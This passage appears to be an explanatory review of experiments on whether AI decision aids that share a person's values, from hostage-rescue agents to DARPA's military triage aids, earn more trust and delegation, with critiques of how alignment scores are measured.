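Researchers test whether shared values affect trust in a machine by giving people machines with different values. Most of the first tests appeared between 2021 and 2024 and used imagined or simulated problems: a hostage rescue, a shortage of kidneys, a search for gunmen, and a clinic with too many patients. Later studies compared AI advisers with human ones and examined whether it matters what people are told about an AI's values.

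### Agents that seem similar

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked 89 people to plan a hostage rescue with advice from five software agents. Participants first completed the Portrait Value Questionnaire, which measures ten broad values, such as security, power and benevolence. The researchers ranked each person's values and gave the top two to the first agent, the next two to the second, and so on, so the fifth agent promoted the two values that participant cared about least.

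All five agents reported traces of gunpowder in the building and recommended protective gear. Each then added advice that expressed its two values. An agent that stood for security and self-direction, for example, let participants choose their equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper to the police. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar it was to them, using questions from Siegrist and colleagues' 2000 survey, and how much they trusted it.

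Participants trusted agents more when they rated them as more similar. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.46, so when two agents were compared, the one rated more similar was also trusted more about 73% of the time, leaving ties aside. Similarity explained 31% of the variation in trust, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.55, which is a little below what Earle and Cvetkovich found for a nuclear waste agency. Trust ratings still typically differed from what similarity alone would predict by about one point on a five-point scale.

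Participants also chose one agent to take into the building, and more than 72% chose the one they had ranked highest for similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% mentioned balanced advice. Another 16% said the agent's advice had made them trust it, and 16% gave reasons unrelated to values or trust. One participant expected the agent to "back me in my decisions", which describes loyalty more than skill at rescuing hostages.

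However, participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first, although the first promoted their highest values and was meant to seem more similar. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that the first agent often stood for values with little bearing on a rescue, such as universalism, while the second more often stood for security. This fits the theory of salient value similarity, in which only values relevant to the problem affect trust. But the main result then depends on perceived similarity, and someone who simply liked an agent's advice may have rated it as both similar and trustworthy.

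Li and Xu (2025) controlled similarity more directly in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*. In their second experiment, 116 young adults completed a values questionnaire and saw charts comparing their answers with those of two advisers, one whose answers were much closer to theirs than the other's. Half the participants had AI advisers and half had human ones. They then imagined problems in finance, healthcare and recruitment, and said whose advice they would adopt and how certain they were.

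People strongly preferred the similar adviser, whether the advisers were AIs or humans. On average, their preference was about 1.6 standard deviations from no preference. When the problem required a value judgement, the preference was weaker for AI advisers than for human ones. Li and Xu suggest that such problems remind people that an AI has no values of its own. Averaged over AI and human advisers, the preference was no weaker for factual problems than for value judgements, even though shared values are a poor reason to expect a better factual answer. Participants knew nothing about the advisers' accuracy, so they had little else to base their choice on.

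### Changing a decision about a kidney

Ratings and imagined choices don't show whether an aid with similar values changes people's decisions. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this with dilemmas about allocating kidneys. They randomly assigned participants to receive no recommendations or recommendations from an AI with either similar or dissimilar ethical values.

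The dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall. But when a participant and the AI disagreed, the participant was more likely to change a decision if the AI was similar. Both can be true because an AI can change a decision only when it disagrees with the participant, and a dissimilar AI disagrees more often.

Suppose a woman judges 100 pairs of patients. A similar AI disagrees with her about 10 of them, and she changes her mind about 4. A dissimilar AI disagrees about 60, and she changes her mind about 12. The dissimilar AI changed three times as many of her decisions, but she changed her mind in only 20% of their disagreements, compared with 40% for the similar AI. The percentages are a better guide to her trust than the totals. Her 90 agreements with the similar AI are weak evidence of trust, because she may have reached those decisions without it.

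Even the percentages may exaggerate the effect of trust, since a similar AI tends to disagree with people about close cases. Suppose a person gives 60% of the weight to years of life gained and 40% to time spent waiting. The similar AI weighs them equally, and the dissimilar AI gives 20% to years gained and 80% to waiting. Patient A would gain more years, patient B has waited longer, and both leads are measured on a common scale.

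She prefers A if A's lead is more than two-thirds the size of B's. The similar AI recommends A once the leads are equal, so it contradicts her only between those points, where her preference is slight. The dissimilar AI contradicts her until A's lead is four times B's, by which point she may be very sure of her choice. She might therefore defer to the similar AI more often even if she trusted both equally. To measure the effect of trust, researchers would need to compare disagreements about equally close cases.

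### Telling people what an AI values

In the kidney experiment, the values the AI displayed in its recommendations mattered more than whether participants perceived it as similar. *Building Human-Aware AI* (Narayanan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes the kidney research, reports that people relied more on an AI whose recommendations showed shared values, but not on one that only claimed to share them. Li and Xu's participants responded strongly to a chart, but they saw no recommendations that could confirm or contradict it.

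Information about an AI's values can also make people rely on it less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday while an AI suggested wording. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values. The researchers made the chart by repeatedly asking the language model GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and security.

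Seeing a chart of the AI's values reduced the share of the text that came from the AI by an average of 20%. Gao and colleagues had expected a bigger effect if the chart also showed participants' own answers for comparison. Instead, participants added more distinctive text of their own only when the chart showed the AI's values alone. Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart. The chart may have worked mainly by reminding people that an AI can have a slant, rather than by helping them judge how well the AI's values matched theirs.

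A person and an aid can also come to share values because the person changes. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports some evidence that feedback about people's own decision-making could influence their judgements about who should receive a kidney, even when the feedback was random and only appeared to come from an AI. Narayanan found that AI predictions could shift people's ethical preferences, and more than predictions from humans did. If an aid agrees with someone after months of use, it may therefore have influenced that person's values instead of learning them.

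A person's values are difficult to measure. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found that they gave different weights to patients' characteristics and used different methods to reach a decision. For example, a person who first rules out some patients and then compares the rest does not have one fixed set of weights that software could copy.

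### Values as weights on health and time

Weights are a more natural description when a decision involves only two costs. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a soldier searching a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone estimates the chance of a threat and a robot adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects the soldier but takes time to deploy. The person and the adviser each evaluate the result with this formula:

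Reward = −w × (cost to health) − (1 − w) × (cost in time)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and someone with a higher w cares more about avoiding injury. In Bhat and colleagues' simulation, meeting a gunman without the vehicle reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle always takes 10 units of time. The vehicle is therefore worth using when w is greater than 1/(1 + p), where p is the chance of a threat.

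This explains why a difference in values matters more when threats are common. Suppose a cautious person has a w of 0.8 and her adviser has a w of 0.5. Their expected costs at two sites would be:

| Chance of a gunman | Person's cost without / with the vehicle | Adviser's cost without / with the vehicle | Preferred choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 5.0 | Both go without |
| 90% | 7.2 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 5.0 | Person uses it, adviser does not |

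At the safer site, she and the adviser make the same choice despite their different values, so she has no reason to notice the difference. At the more dangerous site, the adviser tells her to go in unprotected. In the simulation, trust stayed high despite mismatched values when threats were rare, but fell when threats were common. "High risk" here means a high chance of a threat.

Trust was generally low when the simulated person and the adviser were both extremely risk-averse, even though their values matched. The person judged each recommendation by what happened at that site, whereas the adviser tried to do well on average. If both have a w of 0.95 and a site has a 10% chance of a gunman, using the vehicle there gives a loss of 0.5, compared with an expected loss of 0.95 without it. The adviser is right to recommend the vehicle by the person's own values, but nine times in ten there is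 no gunman and the recommendation seems to have wasted time.

Bhat and colleagues represented trust with a tally of successes and failures like the one in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. If someone begins with the equivalent of eight successes and two failures, then sees one success and nine failures at such sites, her trust falls from 0.80 to 0.45. She becomes less willing to follow advice that matches her values exactly.

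The researchers warn that copying a very risk-averse person's values could reduce both performance and trust, because the team would spend so much time deploying the vehicle. They suggest looking for a compromise between the person's values and the robot's. But the extra time is worth spending according to the person's own weights. Performance falls only by a standard that gives more weight to time than she does, and someone has to justify that standard. A compromise might also lead her to trust advice that she would reject if she considered its average result.

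### Learning a person's priorities during a mission

Bhat and colleagues then tested three advisers on 24 students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed one mission with each adviser, searching 40 sites per mission, 23 of which contained gunmen. One adviser assumed that the student shared its weights. Another estimated the student's weights but still based its recommendations on its own weights. The third, called the adaptive adviser, adopted the estimated weights. The software updated its estimate with Bayes' rule each time the student accepted or rejected a recommendation.

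| Average result | Assumed shared weights | Learned weights but did not adopt them | Learned and adopted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the adaptive adviser more and reported a lower workload with it. Team performance, which the researchers scored according to each student's stated priorities, did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide well and made similar choices whichever adviser they had. If so, the adaptive adviser mostly learned to recommend what students would have done anyway. As with the kidney recommendations, students may have agreed with the adviser more often without relying on it more.

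The students may not have thought about the adviser's values. Nobody told them which strategy it was using, so an adviser that sent a cautious student into dangerous buildings unprotected may simply have seemed bad at its job. The study also used only one, fairly high level of threat, so it supports the simulation's prediction for high risk but does not test its prediction for low risk.

Adapting to each person helped only when the adviser started with a poor estimate of people's values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and another with 30 different students, in which the software started with an estimate based on data from similar people. In that second experiment, average trust was almost identical for the three advisers, at 0.71 to 0.73. Students were less willing to rely on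 the adaptive adviser than on the one that learned nothing (3.70 versus 4.34 out of 7). The researchers suggest that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments made it seem less predictable.

An adviser with typical values may therefore be enough for a group that mostly agrees, as these students did in favouring health over time. It would help much less among medics who disagree about whom to evacuate first, because an average of their priorities might satisfy none of them.

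### A partner with the wrong goal

The most one-sided result comes from Jessica Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*. Lee asked 132 people to imagine that they were doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had 1 to 5 points in each of three categories: profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of illness. Participants had to maximise the total while keeping relationship points at least 10 above profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for each point they fell short of that margin.

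After making their own selection, participants saw the point totals for a supposed partner's selection, but not which patients the partner had chosen. Jessica Lee described the partner as either human or automated. Partners with aligned and misaligned goals had the same overall total, but those with misaligned goals missed the relationship target because they prioritized the wrong kind of points. Participants could keep their own selection or accept the partner's.

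| Partner | Accepted the partner's selection |
|---|---|
| Human, aligned goals | 24 |
| Automated, aligned goals | 15 |
| Human, misaligned goals | 0 |
| Automated, misaligned goals | 0 |

Of the 66 people with an aligned partner, 39 accepted its selection, while none of the 66 with a misaligned partner did. But the misaligned selection also broke a rule and incurred a penalty, so even a participant who cared nothing about the partner's goals had good reason to reject it to protect her score. The experiment therefore shows that people refuse a plan that fails the task they were given, a failure that might reflect the partner's competence as much as its values.

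The aligned partners followed the priorities in the instructions, which were not necessarily the participants' own. Although the instructions did not ask for it, 38 people gave priority to severity, and several said that healthcare should always do so. Their selections scored about 146 points on average, compared with 153 for the best possible selection, and many of them evidently thought that prioritizing severity was worth the lower score. An aid matched to each person's own priorities, as in some military triage trials, might have persuaded more of them.

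The thesis found no significant difference between human and automated partners, but its test compared only the numbers who accepted, 24 with the aligned human and 15 with the aligned machine, and left out those who refused. If each group had 33 people, as the totals suggest, the acceptance rates were 73% and 45%, and a standard comparison of those percentages would find a significant difference. Some participants accepted the human's selection to spare the partner's feelings or help the partner's career, which are reasons unrelated to shared goals.

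Participants who accepted a selection in this experiment were also not fully delegating the decision, since they had already done the task themselves and could see the partner's totals before deciding. They would need more trust to accept the partner's choice of the next 13 patients without seeing it first. Park and colleagues found that people were not necessarily willing to let an AI act for them even when it agreed with their values.

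### Separating competence from values

The designs differ in ways that affect how much each result reveals about values:

| Experiment | Source of the similarity | What researchers recorded | Was competence held constant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostage rescue | Participants' own ratings | Trust and choice of agent | Partly: same facts, different advice |
| Adviser charts | Charts of measured values | Stated willingness to use advice | No information about competence |
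| Kidney allocation | The AI's recommendations | Changes to decisions | Hard to define without agreed answers |
| Search for gunmen | Weights inferred from choices | Trust and advice followed | No: mismatched advice served participants' priorities less well |
| Clinic | An assigned goal | Acceptance of a selection | No: the misaligned selection incurred a penalty |

Mehrotra and colleagues gave every agent the same facts but failed to control how similar the agents seemed. Jessica Lee controlled the partners' goals but made one goal more costly to follow. In the search for gunmen, values and competence are hard to separate even in principle, because a recommendation counts as successful in the model if it serves the person's own weights, so a difference in values looks the same as a mistake.

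Similarity can also affect reliance without involving values. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found that aids that make errors similar to people's own can have benefits, although aids are commonly expected to work best when they complement people's knowledge. A person may therefore take advice more readily from a machine that reasons or fails in a familiar way, regardless of what it gives weight to.

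Other studies have compared perceived competence with moral or social qualities. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy than AI ones, but less capable. Although the decisions were ethical ones, participants accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human experts'. Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) studied AI support for choosing collaborators and found that reliance depended on how intellectually capable the AI seemed rather than how socially capable.

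Both results suggest that people often put competence first. But a morally trustworthy expert may have different priorities from the person she advises, and an AI can have good social skills without sharing anyone's values. Neither result shows what people would do if the more capable aid openly favoured an option they thought wrong.

A more direct test would vary accuracy and values independently, as Twyman and colleagues did with human advisers. Each medic could choose between two triage aids, one that estimates bleeding more accurately and one that ranks casualties by the medic's priority. Researchers could gradually widen the gap in accuracy to find out how many more missed haemorrhages a medic would accept to keep the aid that uses her priority.

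## Matching a decision aid to a particular decision-maker

The fullest attempt to build aids that share a particular person's priorities is In the Moment, a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began with battlefield triage, and for several experiments researchers recruited medics, nurses and others who might have to choose whom to treat first. According to DARPA, most work on aligning AI with human values concerns chat systems and aims to prevent offensive or harmful behaviour. In the Moment researchers study whether people become more willing to delegate to an AI that has been aligned with them individually.

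In its launch announcement, DARPA (2022) explained that the usual tests of AI, which compare a system's answers with answers people agree are right, would not work for difficult triage decisions. Trusted experts disagree about these decisions, so nobody can calculate an aid's error rate on them. An aid's errors on factual questions, such as how fast a soldier is bleeding, still matter, but getting those facts right does not settle whom to treat first.

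Matt Turek managed the programme at its launch. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), he proposed comparing the aid with a trusted human on attributes such as risk tolerance, rule following and values, and expressing the match as an alignment score. He defined trust as willingness to delegate, which combines the attitude of trust with the behaviour it may lead to. However, the experiments usually recorded trust ratings and delegation preferences separately.

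DARPA (2023) contracted Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the aids, and CACI International to run the evaluation.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues first presented a person with dilemmas, which they call probes, and scored each possible choice for what it suggests about her priorities. They measured four attributes.

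| Attribute | How far a medic… | A choice that would score high |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened | Treating a bomber's victim before the bomber |
| Affiliation focus | favours patients with closer ties to her own military unit | Treating a soldier from her unit before a stranger |
| Personal safety | puts her own safety first when there is danger | Waiting for gunfire to stop before reaching a patient |
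| Search or stay | looks for more patients instead of treating those she has found | Leaving a casualty to search the next building |

These are tendencies, not virtues. A high score for affiliation focus means favouritism, and whether an aid should copy it is a separate question.

In *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues (2025) give an example for affiliation, which they call ingroup bias. An army medic is treating casualties after an attack on a remote base, under rules that require her to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. Patient A is a soldier in her unit with substantial internal injuries. Patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. On a scale from 0 to 100, treating A first scores 100 for ingroup bias and treating B first scores 10.

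A medic who treats A may think that internal injuries are more urgent, so one answer is weak evidence of favouritism. Her answers to many probes, including some where the outsider is more badly hurt, would be stronger evidence. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile requires 30 to 50 probes per scenario. They could not ask that many, so they used about twelve per attribute in one experiment and six per scenario in the next.

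People's written answers may also differ from what they do when surrounded by casualties. McVay and colleagues tested this in virtual reality, where participants could move around and treat patients in any order. They report that the attribute scores predicted participants' behaviour, including whom they treated and evacuated first. This suggests that the probes measure more than how people answer written questions.

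### Steering a language model towards a profile

Developers then need an aid that decides according to the profile. The simplest method is to describe the desired attribute in a language model's instructions. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* tested this on 62 scenarios in which cognitive scientists had labelled the choices as high or low on an attribute. In one, an ambulance worker has loaded a wounded man into her ambulance when she learns that he is an armed robber. The shop clerk he shot is just as badly hurt, and there is room for only one patient. Someone who strongly prefers to continue treating current patients would take the robber, and the language model Llama 2 made the same choice when its instructions described that preference.

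Without such instructions, the larger of the two Llama 2 models tested made the high choice 49% of the time and the low choice 51%. These figures must add up to 100% because the model chooses without knowing which target the researchers will compare its choice with, so an accuracy near 50% across both targets does not mean that the model chose at random. With instructions, it matched high targets 80% of the time and low targets 76%.

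A form of voting raised these figures to 83% and 86%. The researchers ran the model five times with instructions for the target and five times with instructions for its opposite, then subtracted the second set of votes from the first. Suppose that three of the five runs for high fairness choose patient A and two choose B, while all five runs for low fairness choose A. The high-fairness runs alone would favor A, but after subtraction A has −2 votes and B has 2, so the aid chooses B. The subtraction removes the model's tendency to choose A regardless of its instructions. Adding more runs for the target alone made no difference.

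*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used instructions without voting on four open models and raised average accuracy from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. Kaleido, a model for judging how values bear on a situation, did best, at up to 83%. But with so few scenarios, small differences between models mean little.

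A more recent method does not let the language model make the decision at all. In Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the model first sees five similar cases with scores, then scores every option on every attribute. A simple formula picks the option whose scores (s) are closest to the person's target profile (t):

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …]

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Treating one patient scores 0.9 on both attributes, and treating another scores 0.3 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation. Their distances from her profile are 0.71 and 0.51, so the aid selects the second patient. Treating the first is closer to her profile on merit, but it would show far more favouritism than her profile does.

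Anyone can inspect these scores, and developers can reuse them for a medic with a different profile. But the formula counts every attribute equally, which is itself a value judgement, and it can include attributes that are irrelevant to the case. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company added a step to predict which attributes are relevant.

Kitware's researchers also used this kind of scoring for the choice of whether to treat the soldier or the enemy. The unsteered model chose the enemy and cited the rules of engagement. When steered toward a target of 90 for ingroup bias, it chose the soldier, even though the scenario's rules required neutrality. Steering raised the average alignment score across their triage tests by 31%.

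### What the alignment score measures

Adams and colleagues calculate that score from the average attribute value of the aid's choices. With values between 0 and 1, it is:

Alignment score = 1 − |average value of the aid's choices − target value|

If the target is 0.9 and the aid makes three choices worth 1.0 and one worth 0.1, its average is 0.775 and its alignment score is 0.875.

An average does not show which cases produced it. Suppose a medic favours her own unit in five cases out of ten, and an aid favours it in the other five. They disagree about all ten cases, but if favouring the unit counts as 1 and not favouring it as 0, both average 0.5 and the alignment score is a perfect 1.

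Cohn and colleagues found another problem with single numbers. In an internal test, alignment scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for decisions that the researchers had written to match the target perfectly. They switched to comparing whole distributions. A technique called kernel density estimation turns a person's few answers into a smooth curve, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far that curve (P) is from the aid's (Q). For a finite set of choices, the divergence is:

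JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M is the average of P and Q

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a medic favours her unit in 80% of cases, the divergence is 0 for an aid that also favours it in 80% of cases, 0.11 for one that always favours it, and 0.28 for one that favours it in 20%.

Unlike an average, a distribution can distinguish a medic who always makes moderate choices from one who alternates between extremes. It still doesn't record which choice a medic made in which case, so the medic and aid who disagreed in all ten cases would again match perfectly. A more informative profile would include what changes her choice, such as how much worse a stranger's injuries must be before she treats him ahead of a soldier from her unit. An aid with the same threshold would be much more likely to agree with her about a new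 pair of patients.

### From a null result to a partial one

The first structured test, by Cohn and colleagues, found that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes it measured: how strongly participants tried to save the most lives, and how strongly they favoured patients likely to recover a good quality of life. The 32 participants were military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. They saw decisions by AI systems with various profiles, without knowing whether a human or an AI had made them.

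The researchers thought they had asked too few questions to measure people's profiles well, and that the scenarios had left participants unsure how to apply their priorities. For the next experiment, they added a standard estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were. They also showed participants the options the decision-maker had rejected, and cut each scenario to six probes. This time, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to delegate for saving the most lives, but not for quality of life. Because they changed several things at once, the experiment cannot show which changes mattered.

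Cohn and colleagues then changed how they calculated the profiles. Instead of using experts' fixed scores for each choice, they compared participants' answers with those of a larger group who had answered the same probes. When they reanalysed the experiment this way, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method is reasonable, since an expert can misjudge what a choice says about the person who made it. But the researchers adopted it after the old one failed for quality of life, and someone who tries enough scoring methods may find one that works by chance. The result for quality of life therefore needs confirmation from new participants, with the scoring method fixed in advance.

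### Later results

Other researchers in the programme found the effect for more attributes. Summerville, Marti and colleagues first presented the idea in a short conference paper, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (2025). *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (online 2025, journal issue 2026) then reported two studies by Summerville's group. In the first, which used a mass-casualty scenario, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes. The second had more realistic medical details and added two types of AI decision-maker. Alignment with the AI predicted both trust in it and willingness to use it. An effect found across six attributes is less likely to come from the wording of a few dilemmas than Cohn and colleagues' original finding, which covered only one.

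McVay and colleagues' evaluation gives the most detailed figures. CACI led it, although two of the researchers worked for Kitware, which builds the aids. The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then selected the AI profiles that matched the participant most closely (aligned) and least closely (misaligned). Participants saw decisions from both and from an unsteered baseline, and rated their trust in each.

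| Measure | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, AI aligned on one attribute | r = 0.22 | 189 ratings from 63 people |
| Trust, AI aligned on several attributes | r = 0.23 | 256 ratings from 64 people |
| Preference for delegating to the aligned AI over the baseline | Odds ratio 2.75 | 256 observations |
| Forced choices in favour of the aligned AI over the baseline | 85% | – |

The correlations with trust are statistically significant but small. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22² ≈ 0.048). If two ratings were picked at random, the better-aligned AI would have the higher one only about 57% of the time. The equivalent figure in Mehrotra and colleagues' hostage experiment was 73%, but participants there had judged the similarity for themselves. Choosing the most and least similar profiles also tends to produce a stronger correlation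 than an ordinary mix of aids would. If all 189 ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.08 to 0.35, so alignment could account for anywhere from less than 1% to about 12% of the variation.

The odds of preferring the aligned AI were 2.75 times as high for each additional unit of alignment, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. McVay and colleagues do not state how large a unit is, so this odds ratio is hard to compare with those from other studies.

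People can choose the aligned AI 85% of the time even if alignment explains little of the variation in their trust. Suppose one medic rates the aligned AI at 3.3 and the baseline at 3.1, while a more trusting colleague rates them at 4.6 and 4.4. Alignment explains only about 2% of the variation in these four ratings, because the two medics differ much more from each other than either does between the two AIs. Yet both would choose the aligned AI every time. A forced choice shows which aid someone prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it or whether she would rather use neither.

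The 85% figure is therefore evidence that steering made the AI more attractive, not that 85% of medics would delegate to it. It matches the target for the programme's second phase, which, according to Kitware, began in April 2025 and aims to raise the preference for aligned aids over baseline systems from 60% to 85%. That phase also extends the work to cyber security, where people may disagree about whether to protect secret data or keep a system running.

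### Whether "aligned" means more than "agrees with me"

A medic who sees an aid choose as she would might trust it because it shares her priorities, or just because it agreed with her. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested the effect of agreement directly. They recruited 263 civilians without medical training from Reddit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each participant made four triage choices, then saw an AI's choices in similar scenarios. For instance, if a participant had chosen between a child and another casualty, the AI faced the same kind of choice with a different child and a different injury. The researchers gave an alignment score of 1 if the participant and the AI made equivalent choices and 0 if they made opposite ones.

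Agreement increased the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. The simple correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 among Reddit users and 0.22 among the others, similar to what McVay and colleagues found with elaborate profiles of military medics. A correlation of about 0.2 therefore does not show that people have recognised an aid's underlying values. The participants and tasks differed between the studies, however, so the comparison does not prove that the profiles add nothing. The trust survey also included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, so part of the correlation may come from measuring agreement twice.

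Smith and colleagues also varied whether the AI's choice came with an explanation shown automatically, an explanation behind a button, or no explanation. Participants who got no explanation tended to trust the AI less than those who had the button, with odds of 0.64 to 1, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button (p = 0.82).

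The paper nevertheless concludes that explanations mattered most when participants already agreed with the AI. Its statistical model does not support this. The tests for such a pattern were far from significant (p = 0.36 and 0.89), and the estimated effect of explanations was larger when the AI had disagreed with the participant. Going without an explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 in that case, compared with about 0.90 when the AI had agreed.

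To separate the effect of shared priorities from that of frequent agreement, researchers could show a medic two aids that agree with her equally often, say in seven cases out of ten. The first would differ from her only when two patients were almost equally deserving by her own standards. The second would favour one unit and differ from her whenever a member of that unit was among the wounded. If she trusted both equally, she would be responding to how often they agreed with her, but if she trusted the first more, she would have noticed what the disagreements had in common.

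### Delegating to an unidentified medic

In October 2025, British and American researchers tested the programme's methods on military medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the researchers measured merit focus, affiliation focus and priorities about the quality and quantity of life. Participants made decisions in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the responses of a lead "medic" who was aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl published the announcement in March 2026 without results, and said it would use its analysis of the trials in further research.

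Hiding that the decision aid is an AI, as Cohn and colleagues also did, prevents participants' general opinions of machines from affecting their answers, but it also limits the conclusion. A medic who delegates to someone she believes is a like-minded colleague may assume he has training, compassion and a willingness to answer for his mistakes. She might not trust software as much, even if it made identical choices. Li and Xu's participants cared less about similarity in value judgements when they knew the adviser was an AI, and Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines making moral decisions. The effect of alignment on willingness to delegate to a known AI could therefore be smaller than these trials suggest. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants at the start that they would be delegating to an AI.

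The programme's developers also describe the aid's eventual role in different ways. Smith and colleagues quote the programme's aim as algorithms that can take over decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning without a person overseeing each one. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) states that a human must always be able to override the system's recommendation. A medic who can override an aligned aid gives up less by choosing it, but she has to keep watching its decisions while she treats her own patients. The participants who rated completed decisions on a screen did not have to divide their attention this way, and no real patient depended on whom they trusted.

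## Agreement on the decision and agreement on the reasons

The alignment scores in the military trials compare an aid's choices with a medic's, but not the reasons for those choices. Suppose a medic would evacuate one soldier first because he is the most likely to survive, and the software chooses the same soldier. She may still object if she learns that it chose him because he belongs to her unit. Park and colleagues distinguish two kinds of alignment, and an adviser can have either without the other. Decision alignment means recommending the option that a person's values favour, and reason alignment means justifying a recommendation by those values.

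In one of their dilemmas, a woman's best friend, Maya, has spent months planning her thirtieth birthday party and is anxious about it. The woman is burned out and behind on a major presentation for Monday. If she cares more about people close to her than about personal success, the study would give her these three advisers:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Go to the party | Maya has always supported her and should not face this milestone alone |
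| Decision only | Go to the party | Coping with a busy schedule shows competence and builds her reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | She is too exhausted to be good company, and can give Maya proper attention later |

### Choosing whom to ask

Park and colleagues recruited 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Each completed a 21-item values questionnaire, and the researchers used the scores to build that person's three advisers. Each adviser appeared as a coloured chatbot and kept the same kind of alignment across eight dilemmas. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as independence and security. After reading the three replies to a dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

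Participants chose the reasons-only adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-only one 29%. The reasons-only adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7). Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to offer an alternative, as long as it starts from something they care about.

The same figures could arise if participants ignored the reasons. Two of the three advisers, the fully aligned and the decision-only, always recommended the same option. Suppose people pick an adviser who recommends the option they would choose anyway, and the questionnaire predicts that option correctly 60% of the time. These two advisers would then each be picked about 30% of the time, and the reasons-only adviser the other 40%. Participants also had no reliable preference between the first two advisers, who differed only in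 their reasons.

To rule this out, researchers could ask people what they would do before showing them advice, and add a fourth adviser who disagreed with both their decision and their reasons. Park and colleagues inferred people's preferred decisions from the questionnaire, and acknowledge that people's choices may reflect circumstances and values the questionnaire does not capture.

Participants may also have found the reasons hard to tell apart. Before the study, 42 other people checked the replies and recognised the intended value in 94% of them. But when they compared two replies with the same recommendation, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average.

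The choice of values may have helped the reasons-only adviser too. Most participants (88%) put concern for others above self-interest, so in dilemmas like Maya's this adviser usually recommended the self-interested option for unselfish reasons. Its advantage was larger in those dilemmas, perhaps because some participants simply liked hearing that staying at home was the caring thing to do.

### Choosing whom to let act

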